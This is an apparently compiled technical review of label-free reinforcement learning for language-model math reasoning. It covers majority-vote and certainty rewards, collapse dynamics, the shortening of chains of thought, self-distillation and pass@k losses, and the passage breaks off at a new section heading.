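Randomly flipping rewards shrinks the expected update without changing its direction. When 30% of rewards are flipped, the update has 40% of its original magnitude. Flips based on response length all favor short responses, so their effects add up, and at 30% the update points slightly away from the correct direction. Majority voting assigned the wrong reward to 7.5% of these samples, and its update had a corrected cosine of 0.997 with the correct one, so its errors behaved like random flips.

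Certainty rewards have less of this protection because a reward for confident wording favours the same kind of response on every problem. For self-certainty, the corrected cosine was 0.90, and controlling for response length raised it to 0.97.

### Learning from problems the model gets wrong

An experiment by He and colleagues shows more directly how training on one problem affects another. They chose six MATH-500 problems on which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately, using the average log-probability per token as the reward. After every run, they checked the model's greedy answers to two other problems it had initially got wrong. Both became correct, even though the training had reinforced a wrong solution.

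However, the two test problems were unusually favourable. They were the same two that had gone from wrong to right in the 25-problem experiment, where the samples with the highest reward were already mostly correct. A general increase in confidence would be enough to fix them. The result shows that sharpening on one problem can spread to another, but it is little evidence of how often this would help on problems chosen at random.

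In a second experiment, He and colleagues selected 32 DAPO problems on which the model had a clear majority for a wrong answer, then trained the model on them with majority voting. At most one or two pseudo-labels were correct during the early steps, and none were after 100 steps. Accuracy still rose on this experiment's broader tests, AIME 2024 and a 40-problem AMC set from 2023.

Errors cancelling out cannot be the whole explanation here, because almost every label was wrong. The model may have learned something useful that wrong and right solutions share, such as the answer format. Zhang and colleagues attribute early gains from certainty rewards partly to models learning to format their answers correctly, which raises the score without improving the mathematics. Wilson and colleagues also caution that Qwen models can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness.

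### Ground-truth training still ends ahead

Wilson and colleagues' two Qwen3-4B-Base runs received nearly identical updates but produced different models. After 20 steps, pass@1 on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with votes and by 26.2 with the answer key. Majority accuracy over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with the answer key. The voting run therefore gained about nine-tenths as much as the answer-key run in pass@1, but only about a quarter as much in majority accuracy. Most of its pass@1 gain came from more consistently giving answers that were already in the majority.

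If leftover noise in each update causes the gap, larger batches should narrow it. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap at step 10, but the gap at that step was no larger than the difference between repeated runs.

In the voting run, the gap between the model's self-assigned reward and its accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while in the ground-truth run it stayed at 0.09 to 0.10. So by step 20, long before accuracy fell, the voting run was already putting more weight on wrong majority answers.

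### What a collapsed model writes

After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues' model answered 1 to every question, with incoherent text around the answer. This earns the maximum reward because the samples always agree.

A model's reasoning can stay coherent after its accuracy collapses. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority voting. Accuracy rose temporarily and then collapsed after about 500 steps. In two samples from step 846, the model works out the correct answer but gives 0 as its final answer, and both samples received a reward of 1. One question asks how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, and the model correctly calculates 0.2 moles × 342 grams per mole = 68.4 grams. The other asks for the top speed of a wheel driven by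 a torque τ₀ against friction that grows with speed, and the model derives the correct formula, τ₀/*k*.

In these two cases, the model could still solve the problem but no longer reported the solution. A falling score therefore does not prove that a model has lost the ability to reason, although the incoherent text in Shafayat and colleagues' run suggests that some models do lose it.

Entropy does not always fall during the collapse, either. It fell in He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, but Shafayat and colleagues describe the text before the repeated answer as close to random, so its token entropy was very high. A model can converge on one final answer while the text before it becomes more varied.

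*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the different final answers in each training batch. As accuracy collapsed, the count dropped rapidly, until the model gave the same answer throughout a batch and then from one batch to the next.

The sharpening theorem predicts that a model will settle on one answer per problem, but not that it will give the same answer to different problems. A model that always answers 12 to one question and 7 to another earns as much reward as one that answers 0 to both, so something else must cause the answers to converge across problems.

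### A push that all problems share

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes an explanation based on a model simple enough to solve. Imagine *N* problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. If the probability of answering + to problem *i* is $p_i$, its *logit* is $z_i=\ln\big(p_i/(1-p_i)\big)$. A logit of 0 means that the model is undecided, a positive one means that it leans towards +, and a negative one means that it leans towards −. Each logit has two parts:

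$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

The first, $u_i$, affects only problem *i*. The second, *v*, affects all problems in the same way, and the coupling λ sets how strongly. In a language model, *v* could stand for a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

With three samples per problem, majority voting pushes a logit by an average of

$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when the model leans towards + and negative when it leans towards −, so voting strengthens the existing preference. If ⟨*F*⟩ is the average of *F* over all problems and η is the step size, training changes each logit at the rate

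$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

The first term is the problem's own sharpening, which slows as *N* grows because each problem comes up less often in training. The second term is a push common to all problems. It does not weaken with *N*, because every problem in every batch contributes to *v*.

When half the problems lean one way and half lean the other, the common push is zero. Whether it stays near zero depends on how confident the model is. Suppose half the logits are +0.5 and half are −0.5, and chance in sampling moves all of them up by 0.1. The logits are now 0.6 and −0.4, with *F* values of +0.067 and −0.047. The average is +0.010, which pushes every logit further up. If the logits start at ±2 instead, the same shift gives *F* values of +0.076 and −0.084, and the average of −0.004 pushes the logits back down.

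The changeover comes at $|z|=\ln(2+\sqrt3)\approx1.317$. Ding calls the range below it the unstable window, which covers problems where the probability of + is between 21% and 79%. While all problems are inside the window, any shared shift grows.

Each problem's own sharpening makes the model more confident, which eventually moves the problem out of the window. Once the problems have left, the shared shift shrinks. The result depends on whether they leave before the shift has grown large enough to change their answers. A larger training set delays their exit without weakening the shift.

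### An illustration with numbers

If all problems start with a logit of size *a*, the shared shift grows by a factor of $e^{\Lambda}$ before they leave the window, where

$$\Lambda=\lambda^2 N\,\ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)}$$

and $F^*\approx0.096$ is the value of *F* at the edge of the window. In Ding's simulations, collapse set in when Λ reached about 2.6, which gives a critical number of problems:

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\ln\big(F^*/F(a)\big)}$$

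The value 2.6 depends weakly on the size of the random imbalance that starts the process. Increasing the batch size 16-fold, which changes that imbalance, only roughly doubled the critical number.

Take an initial logit of 0.5, so that the model gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, and a coupling of 0.1. Then *F*(*a*) is about 0.058, the logarithm is 0.514, and $N_c\approx2.6/(0.01\times0.514)\approx506$. Ding's simulations with these values put the critical number at about 536. The formula for Λ gives the following growth for training sets of different sizes:

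| Number of problems | Growth of a shared shift |
|---|---|
| 32 | 1.2 times |
| 128 | 1.9 times |
| 512 | 14 times |
| 2,048 | about 37,000 times |

The last figure is unreliable because the formula holds only while the shift is small, and the shift outweighs the problems' separate preferences well before that point. In simulated runs that collapsed, the self-assigned reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level expected from guessing between two answers.

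### Small and large training sets

He and colleagues had already found that whether a real language model collapses depends on the number of training problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on random subsets of DAPO containing 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 problems. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step. The model remained stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs at the three smallest sizes with three random seeds.

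The illustration's critical size of 506 lies between 128 and 512, but it is not a fit to their data. Nobody measured the coupling in their model, and the value of 0.1 is arbitrary. The same formula gives a critical size of about 126 for a coupling of 0.2 and about 2,000 for a coupling of 0.05. Ding's theory explains why a threshold should exist but does not predict where it will be for a given language model.

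The figure of 512 is not a general limit either. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in ten passes over 919 past AIME problems, or in three passes over the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems. Both results are compatible with Ding's theory, in which a model that starts more confident can train on more problems without collapsing. The theory predicts no collapse, however many problems there are, when every problem starts outside the unstable window.

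He et al. suggest another explanation for why small training sets are safe, which is that the model overfits to a few problems without changing its behaviour more widely. With 32 problems, its KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057 after 600 steps, and with 512 it was about twice that. Shafayat et al. suggest that on a small set the model's sampled answers soon agree on every problem, so the vote no longer provides a training signal, while a large set keeps supplying problems on which they disagree. This is close to an informal version of Ding's account. Under either explanation, a model can be "stable", meaning that its general accuracy survives, without having found the right answers to the problems it trained on.

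### How well has the theory held up?

Ding's network experiments used a small Transformer, not a pretrained language model. The Transformer reads six digits and judges whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained it briefly with correct labels, so that it was partly competent, and then switched to majority voting. The model collapsed more often when the training set was larger and when it began less confident.

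In the most informative test, Ding removed the shared push by changing the network's output so that swapping the two halves of the input always reversed the answer. This cancels out any general preference for +. The changed network never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back in, collapse returned and became more frequent as the bias grew. The shared push therefore caused the collapse, at least in this network.

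Predicting which networks would collapse was harder. Forecasts based on measurements before training separated risky networks from safe ones fairly well, but they underestimated how often networks would collapse. Overall, they were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. One network the theory rated as safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Part of the difficulty is that the theory assumes the coupling between problems is fixed, but it can change as a network learns.

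Ding also rewarded the network for using + and − equally often across a batch. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned a different rule unrelated to the sums. A shared push can therefore ruin accuracy without producing one repeated answer, and counting distinct answers would not detect this failure.

Experiments by Ye and colleagues offer some indirect support from language models. They set the rewards by vote but blocked updates through the tokens of the final answer, so training could not directly make a popular answer more likely everywhere. Three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters then trained without collapsing, as would be expected if shared updates to the answer tokens drive the collapse. However, the method also replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one based on each answer's share of the samples,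 so the comparison with ordinary majority voting does not isolate the effect of blocking the answer tokens.

### Do the two explanations conflict?

Wilson and colleagues describe the effect of a single update, while Ding describes how effects build up over many. The two accounts have compatible starting points, because when half the problems in Ding's model favour each answer, their effects cancel, much as the errors do in Wilson and colleagues' measurements. But every update changes the model whose answers are counted in the next vote. A chance imbalance towards one answer therefore makes another in the same direction more likely, which measurements of a single update cannot show.

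Wilson and colleagues tested whether errors accumulate by comparing the errors from steps 3 to 11. The average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the ground-truth updates. The errors were only weakly related, but their sum still grew slightly faster than a random walk. If an overlap of 0.03 persisted, the formula for adding gradients implies that the shared part of the error would outweigh the unrelated part after roughly 33 steps. Nine steps are too few to tell whether the overlap persists, or whether it is the kind of push that Ding describes. Wilson and colleagues' analysis ends at step 20, hundreds of steps before the collapses that other researchers observed.

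The two papers differ over which training sets are risky. Wilson et al. expect errors to accumulate when a model trains repeatedly on the same problems, so they recommend fresh and varied ones. Ding's theory implies that a larger set of undecided problems is more dangerous, and Ding suggests training in small portions but has not tested this. On collapse, the existing runs favour Ding. The model in He et al. trained on the same 32 problems 600 times without collapsing, while the model in Shafayat et al. began to decline on DAPO before it had seen any problem twice.

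## How do the chains of thought change, and when does shortening them hurt?

How a model's chain of thought changes during label-free training depends on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response makes responses short, and rewarding low average entropy can fill them with repetition. Majority voting and self-certainty often change the text more slowly. Shortening a chain of thought does little harm, and can help, when the lost text was repetition. It hurts when the lost text included checks that would have caught a mistake, and the harm is greater on problems with many steps. The clearest evidence about lost checks comes from training that uses correct answers, so it shows what could go wrong in label-free training but not how often.

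### What each reward does to the text

The five rewards that He and colleagues compared on DAPO failed in different ways. Sequence probability made the model confident and its answers too brief. Average log-probability and negative token-level entropy, two other certainty rewards, led it to pad its responses with repeated text. Accuracy declined more gradually with self-certainty and majority voting, and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

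The formulas explain why brevity and repetition pay. Suppose a 200-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.30 per token, and the model then repeats itself. Repeated text is easy to predict, so give each extra token a probability of 0.999:

| Repeated tokens added | Average log-probability | Sequence probability, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| 200 | −0.15 | 0.82 |
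| 800 | −0.06 | 0.45 |

Adding 800 tokens of padding doesn't change the solution, but it brings the average log-probability about five times closer to its maximum of zero. Token-level entropy also improves, because a token with probability 0.999 has almost no entropy. But sequence probability falls by more than half, because every extra token lowers it.

He and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens would probably reduce the bias towards brevity. However, they tried this correction, average log-probability, in their comparison, and it led to repetition.

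The reason self-certainty lasted longer is less clear. He et al. consider it less aggressive than maximising probability directly, but it is an average over tokens, so predictable padding can raise it too.

Self-certainty is also not always the less damaging reward. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the same two averaged rewards on several models. On Qwen2.5-3B, it was the only one of the three that lasted all 80 steps. On Qwen3-1.7B, however, training with self-certainty lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.7% to 53.2%, while training with token-level entropy raised it to 70.2%.

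Majority voting rewards only the final answer, so it neither directly shapes the wording of the chain of thought nor keeps it coherent. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model, for example, produced incoherent text.

### Early gains from finishing the answer

The prompt asks the model to put its final answer in a box, and a response scores only if the grading program can find that answer. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the early gain comes from the program finding an answer in more of the responses.

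They trained Qwen2.5-3B with self-certainty on 7,500 MATH problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.4% before training to 58.3% at step 20, then fell to 45.4% by step 80. They also counted right answers that had been lost to bad formatting:

| Responses on MATH-500 | Before training | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
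| Wrong answer, any format | 205 | 206 | 235 |

By step 20, the model had gained 28 scored answers, but the total number of right answers had slipped from 291 to 289. Better formatting therefore accounts for the whole gain. By step 40, the total was down to 261. (The paper's text puts it at 235, which is the number of wrong answers.)

Formatting often failed because responses reached the token limit, which was 3,072 on MATH-500. In one example, the original Qwen3-1.7B had to find the remainder when a tenth-degree polynomial is divided by $x^2-1$. It reached the correct answer, −13*x* + 3, after about 2,800 tokens. It then confirmed the answer by substituting *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, started discussing whether to write it as 3 − 13*x*, and hit the limit before giving a final answer.

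After 40 steps of training with token-level entropy, the model solved the same problem briefly and correctly. After 80 steps, it made an addition error and answered −5*x* + 3. Substituting *x* = 1 would have exposed the mistake, because the polynomial equals −10 there and the proposed remainder equals −2. The original model had made this check, but the trained model answered without checking.

Results for Qwen3-4B suggest the same change can help on one test and hurt on another. With token-level entropy as the reward, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 59.1% to 78.8% over 80 steps. On AIME 2025, where the problems are harder and responses could run to 20,480 tokens, accuracy started at 50.0%, rose at first, and ended at 30.8%. A model that stops sooner gains most when the limit is tight and the problems are short. The AIME figures are rough because the drop is only about five problems.

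### Fewer words such as "but" and "wait"

Zhang and colleagues also tracked 14 *transitional words*, including "but", "wait", "check", "maybe" and "alternatively", which often introduce a doubt, a condition or a new approach. Their frequency fell from 0.7% before training to 0.4% at step 20 and 0.3% at step 80 in Qwen2.5-3B's responses, and from 5.4% to 3.4% in Qwen3-1.7B's.

Certainty rewards discourage these words because the words tend to appear where next-token entropy is high. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long chains of thought. Entropy averaged 0.385 per token overall but 1.34 at words that express uncertainty, which made up about 14 in every 1,000 tokens. Deleting these words from a typical response would lower its average entropy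 by about 3.5%, with everything else unchanged. GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group of samples, so a gap of this size could affect which samples it reinforces.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the rise and fall in accuracy as a move from too little confidence to too much, in which the model first stops doubting its correct answers and later stops doubting its wrong ones. The polynomial example fits this account well, but the word counts fit it only loosely. For Qwen2.5-3B, most of the drop in transitional words came in the first 20 steps, while accuracy was rising. For Qwen3-4B trained with self-certainty, the frequency of these words was 4.4% at both step 20 and step 80, yet accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 57.1% to 52.2%. The counts also include words such as "if" and "let", which may have nothing to do with checking.

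### Why lost checks cost more on long problems

Suppose each step of a solution has a 2% chance of being wrong, and any error makes the final answer wrong. Without checks, the chance of solving an *n*-step problem is $0.98^n$. If the model checks every step and repairs 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls to 0.4%, and the chance of solving the problem rises to $0.996^n$.

| Steps in the problem | Solved without checks | Solved with checks |
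|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 67% | 92% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% |

Losing the checks lowers accuracy by about 8 percentage points on a 5-step problem, 25 on a 20-step problem and 45 on a 50-step problem. A test of short problems could miss most of the damage.

The illustration assumes that checking never spoils a correct step. The benefit of checking shrinks as checks spoil more correct steps, and disappears when they spoil about 1.6% of them. Checks also use tokens, which matters when tokens are limited.

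Many real checks are false alarms. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the self-distillation paper, examined four reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. When a model questioned its work with no visible error to prompt it, the chain was already correct about three-quarters of the time. These unneeded checks waste tokens, but they lower accuracy only if the model then abandons correct work or reaches its token limit.

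The same paper tested whether prompting a model to doubt its work helps it recover from a mistake. The researchers cut off incorrect attempts by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base at various points, added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the model continue. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer, although the phrase gave no hint of where the error was. Continuing from the same point without the phrase worked less often, and almost never when 90% of the failed attempt was kept.

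### Training a model not to express doubt

If doubt helps models recover from errors, training them not to express it should lower accuracy. In the companion paper, the researchers told models to solve problems without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct solutions. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score fell from 50.0% to 30.0% (six fewer problems), and Qwen3-8B-Base's fell from 16.7% to 3.3% (four fewer). Wrong labels cannot explain the loss, because all the training solutions were correct.

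The larger study by Kim and colleagues examined self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. The student, the copy that learns, receives only the problem, while the teacher also receives a correct solution, so this training is not label-free. The student generates a response, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at each position.

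The teacher writes less and expresses less uncertainty when it can see the solution. On 100 DAPO problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote an average of 13,054 tokens without help, including about 183 uses of ten words that express uncertainty. When given the full solution, it wrote 1,873 tokens and used those words about 9 times. A student trained to match this teacher learns to write with the same confidence, even though it won't have the solution that the confidence depends on.

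Kim and colleagues trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 DAPO problems. Self-distillation lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 41% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, about 46% for Qwen3-1.7B, and about 12% for Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, from a different model family, also ended below its starting accuracy. In contrast, ground-truth training raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%.

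One AIME problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the three columns, also read as numbers, add up to 99. The self-distilled model worked out that the digits in each column must sum to 9. This leaves ten choices per column, so it answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. But it did not apply the column total, which also forces the top row's digits to sum to 8 and leaves only 45 possibilities. The model trained with an answer key found this extra condition, tested several grids and answered 45.

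Two further experiments help explain the decline. In one, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 correct responses, written either with or without the solution in view. Training on responses written without the solution lowered the model's AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on those written with it lowered the score to 20.2%. On MATH-500, training on responses written with the solution lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 65.5%.

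The other experiment used ordinary GRPO with an answer key but penalised the ten uncertainty words, even in correct solutions. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing expressions of doubt causes part of the drop in accuracy. It remains unclear whether losing the words themselves does the harm or losing the reasoning they introduce, since a model that never writes "check" may also check less.

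Self-distillation sometimes helps. Earlier researchers found that it made responses to chemistry questions shorter and more accurate, but Kim and colleagues point out that the dataset had only six main types of question, which appeared in both training and testing. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 128 or fewer mathematics problems, it also scored well on those problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. But on unfamiliar problems, its scores fell more when the training set was smaller. In experiments by He and colleagues, small training sets protected a model from collapse under majority voting, so the benefit of a small set does not extend to every way of training a model on its own outputs.

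The evidence from self-distillation applies more closely to certainty rewards than to majority voting, because self-distillation and certainty rewards both act on the model's confidence at each token. A majority vote doesn't directly reward the model for dropping words like "wait". In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, self-distillation lowered average entropy from 0.378 to 0.248, while ground-truth training raised it to 0.401. Kim and colleagues also found that accuracy fell further when they updated the teacher along with the student, because a more confident student then produced a more confident teacher. Certainty rewards create a similar feedback loop whenever the updated model scores its own next responses.

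### When correct rewards lengthen the chain

Ground-truth training can make chains longer, even though its reward does not depend on length. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, explain this with a simple task. The input is a row of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product, known as the parity. The model first learns from a mixture of short examples, which give the answer immediately, and long ones, which write out the running product after each number.

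Suppose a quarter of the examples are long. The model learns the step-by-step method but not how to compute the product in one go, so its long solutions are right and its short ones are right half the time. It also copies the mixture, so of 100 samples, 25 are long and right, and 37.5 are short and right by luck. Training on the correct samples alone raises the share of long solutions to 25/62.5, or 40%. In general, a share *p* becomes

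$$p'=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which doubles the odds of a long solution. Further rounds bring the share to 57%, 73% and 84%.

A model that always picks its most likely next token switches methods abruptly. After it writes a first number that fits a long solution, the chance that the solution continues is also 2*p*/(1 + *p*). This is above one half only if *p* is above one third, and below that threshold the model stops and guesses. One round of training raises *p* from 25% to 40%, past the threshold. Tsilivis and colleagues saw a similar jump in a small transformer on rows of 50 numbers. Within a few steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from chance to 100%, and its typical response grew from 1 token to 50.

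These rewards come from checking the true answer, and longer solutions spread because they are right more often. Tsilivis and colleagues did not study label-free rewards, but one can apply the formulas to the same starting model, with a row of 50 numbers and a quarter of the solutions long:

| Reward | One short solution | One long solution | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.375 | 0.25 | Short |
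| Average log-probability | −0.49 | −0.03 | Long |
| Majority vote, many samples | 1 for half of them, 0 for the rest | 1 | Long |

Sequence probability favours guessing, because each of the two possible short answers is more probable than the one long solution. Rewarding it would therefore suppress the long solution, which is the only method that works. Average log-probability favours the long solution because its later steps are predictable, but it also rewards padding for the same reason. Majority voting works here because the long solutions all agree, while the short ones split evenly. If the short answers shared a bias towards the wrong answer, the majority could be wrong.

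### Shorter chains that are more accurate

Other researchers have made chains shorter and more accurate at the same time. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own solutions with a method called HSIR. For Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on medical exam questions and school mathematics rose from 62.5% to 73.4%, while average length fell from 1,536 tokens to 885. These results come from the best-performing version, which trains on pairs of right and wrong solutions. HSIR uses an answer key to tell them apart, so it is not label-free either.

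The method changes the training data in two ways. It finds failed solutions that reached the right answer partway through, cuts them off there, and has the model answer immediately. It also removes correct solutions whose steps are too similar to each other, based on the model's internal representations.

An early experiment shows why it matters which text is removed. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on one correct solution per medical question. Choosing the shortest solution made the model's responses shorter but less accurate than choosing one at random. Choosing the solution with the fewest near-duplicate steps made them both shorter and more accurate.

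Their later results make selecting by length look less harmful. Removing only unusually long solutions gave an accuracy of 42.4% on the medical questions and 70.7% on the mathematics, compared with 41.6% and 69.8% with no filter. Removing repetitive solutions was only slightly better, at 42.7% and 71.3%. In a separate test with GRPO, one reward for brevity cut length by 31% with almost no change in average accuracy (69.5% compared with 69.2%). Adding a reward for varied steps instead gave 70.7% with 27% fewer tokens. Mild pressure towards brevity can evidently be safe, at least on problems like these.

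In Zhong and colleagues' tests, shorter chains did not make HSIR's models brittle. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on medical questions, scored 28.8% on a set of difficult science questions after the first round and 34.6% after the third. With a comparison method that lacked HSIR's filtering, the score fell from 23.7% to 22.5%.

These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' if HSIR mostly removed repetition and self-distillation mostly removed checks. But repetition and checks are difficult to tell apart automatically. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that steps in a rigorous derivation can look alike and still be necessary. The same is true of a check that redoes a calculation.

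### Does length matter by itself?

Comparing long and short responses can be misleading, because models write more when they are struggling. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with length up to a point and then falls, partly because models fail to recognise a correct answer and keep going. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length made little difference on easy or very hard questions. On questions a model solves some of the time, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct response, and much shorter or much longer responses were less accurate.

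*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) comes closest to varying length alone. It compares responses that follow the same plan but spell it out at different lengths. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, longer responses were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25. With the plan held fixed, the effect nearly vanished. Across independently trained reasoning models, accuracy on MATH-500 differed by about half a percentage point between longer and shorter responses. Extra length did help some models that had not been trained for reasoning, but those results were on easier school problems.

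This supports the view that cutting words is safe if the reasoning stays the same. However, the comparison used finished models, not models that became terser through label-free training. In the experiments by He and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, confidence and the reasoning itself changed along with length, so the results do not show how much of the accuracy loss came from dropping checks.

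## Why does sampling fewer different solutions hurt on harder problems?

On an easy problem, most of a model's samples are already correct, so the model loses little by dropping its less common answers. On a hard problem, the correct answer is often one of the less common ones. Training a model to repeat its most common answers can therefore raise its average test accuracy while making it much less likely to solve harder problems, even with many attempts. In experiments that used majority voting to train models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, pass@1 almost always rose, while pass@16 usually fell. Training with an answer key can also lower pass@k, but unlike majority voting, it does not penalise correct answers for being rare.

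### How an average hides the loss

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model gets the easy one right in 70% of samples and the hard one in 5%. After training, the figures are 99% and 0.5%. If each sample is correct with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Samples per problem | Easy problem, before → after | Hard problem, before → after | Average, before → after |
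|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 → 0.99 | 0.05 → 0.005 | 0.38 → 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.91 → 1.00 | 0.10 → 0.01 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.56 → 0.08 | 0.78 → 0.54 |
| 64 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.98 → 0.64 |

With one sample per problem, the trained model looks clearly better. With two samples, the models tie, and with more, the original model is ahead. On the hard problem, the original model needs 20 attempts on average to find the correct answer, and the trained model needs 200.

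The reason is that pass@1 and pass@16 weight problems differently. A small change in *p* changes pass@*k* by that amount multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For one sample, this factor is always 1, so a point gained on the easy problem makes up for a point lost on the hard one. For 16 samples, it is about 7.4 at *p* = 0.05 and practically zero at *p* = 0.70. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) expresses the same fact by writing the chance that all *k* samples fail as $e^{-ks}$, where $s=-\log(1-p)$. As *k* grows, only problems with a small *s*, the hardest ones, still affect the average.

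A high pass@16 is useful only if someone can tell which of the 16 samples is correct. A programmer can run tests, and a mathematician can sometimes use a proof checker. A user who takes the most common answer gains nothing from one correct sample in 16. But rare correct samples matter for label-free training even without a checker, because a later vote can only pick an answer that appears in some sample.

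### Pass@1 rises and pass@16 falls

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, measured both quantities before and after training with TTRL's majority-vote reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on three sets of problems: the MATH training set, MATH-500, and the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The results on two AIME papers, in percent, were:

| Model and training set | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
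|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 10.0 | 32.4 | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| 4B, MATH training set | 12.1 | 23.2 | 6.8 | 28.6 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | 10.0 | 28.0 | 7.2 | 29.9 |
| 4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| 8B, before training | 12.0 | 39.4 | 8.2 | 30.8 |
| 8B, MATH training set | 16.7 | 37.6 | 15.6 | 35.9 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 17.7 | 40.1 | 16.5 | 34.3 |
| 8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 11.4 | 25.4 |

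After training on AIME 2024 itself, the 4B model scored 16.7% on that exam with one sample and 16.7% with 16. These scores can be equal only if each problem's samples are either all correct or all wrong. The model therefore solved 5 of the 30 problems every time and never solved the other 25, so extra samples didn't help. Before training, it could solve nearly ten of the problems within 16 attempts. This matches the sharpening theorem, which predicts that training leaves the model with one answer per problem.

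Each of the six trained models was compared with its original on five tests, giving 30 comparisons. Pass@1 rose in 28 of them. Pass@16 fell in 24, stayed the same in one and rose in five, all with the 8B model. After training on MATH, for example, the 8B model's pass@16 on AIME 2025 rose from 30.8% to 35.9%, and its pass@1 nearly doubled. Sharpening the distribution of answers to each problem separately cannot raise pass@16 on problems where the correct answer is in the minority, so these gains suggest that training on some problems made correct answers more likely on others.

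Single AIME results are imprecise because one problem is worth 3.3 points. The 4B model's drop from 32.4% to 23.2% is about three problems. The five tests also included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which pass@16 fell in all six runs. This is weaker evidence than it seems because each question has four options. Random guessing would give a pass@16 of 99%, so a model that guesses less can score lower without losing any ability.

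Other models gave mixed results. After OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, a model from outside the Qwen family, was trained on MATH-500, its pass@16 fell on all five tests, although its pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 33.8% to 63.8%. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a much larger model, was trained on AIME 2024, its pass@1 rose from 57.0% to 63.0% and its pass@16 from 80.8% to 86.2%. That training lasted only 30 steps and adjusted a small set of added parameters, so the result does not show that size protects a model from a drop in pass@16.

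The size of the loss also depended on the reward. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH with a certainty reward (negative token-level entropy), pass@16 on AIME 2024 fell only from 32.4% to 31.3%, compared with 23.2% under voting. In theory, certainty rewards narrow the chains of thought more than voting does, but this run lost fewer correct answers.

### Do correct minority answers disappear?

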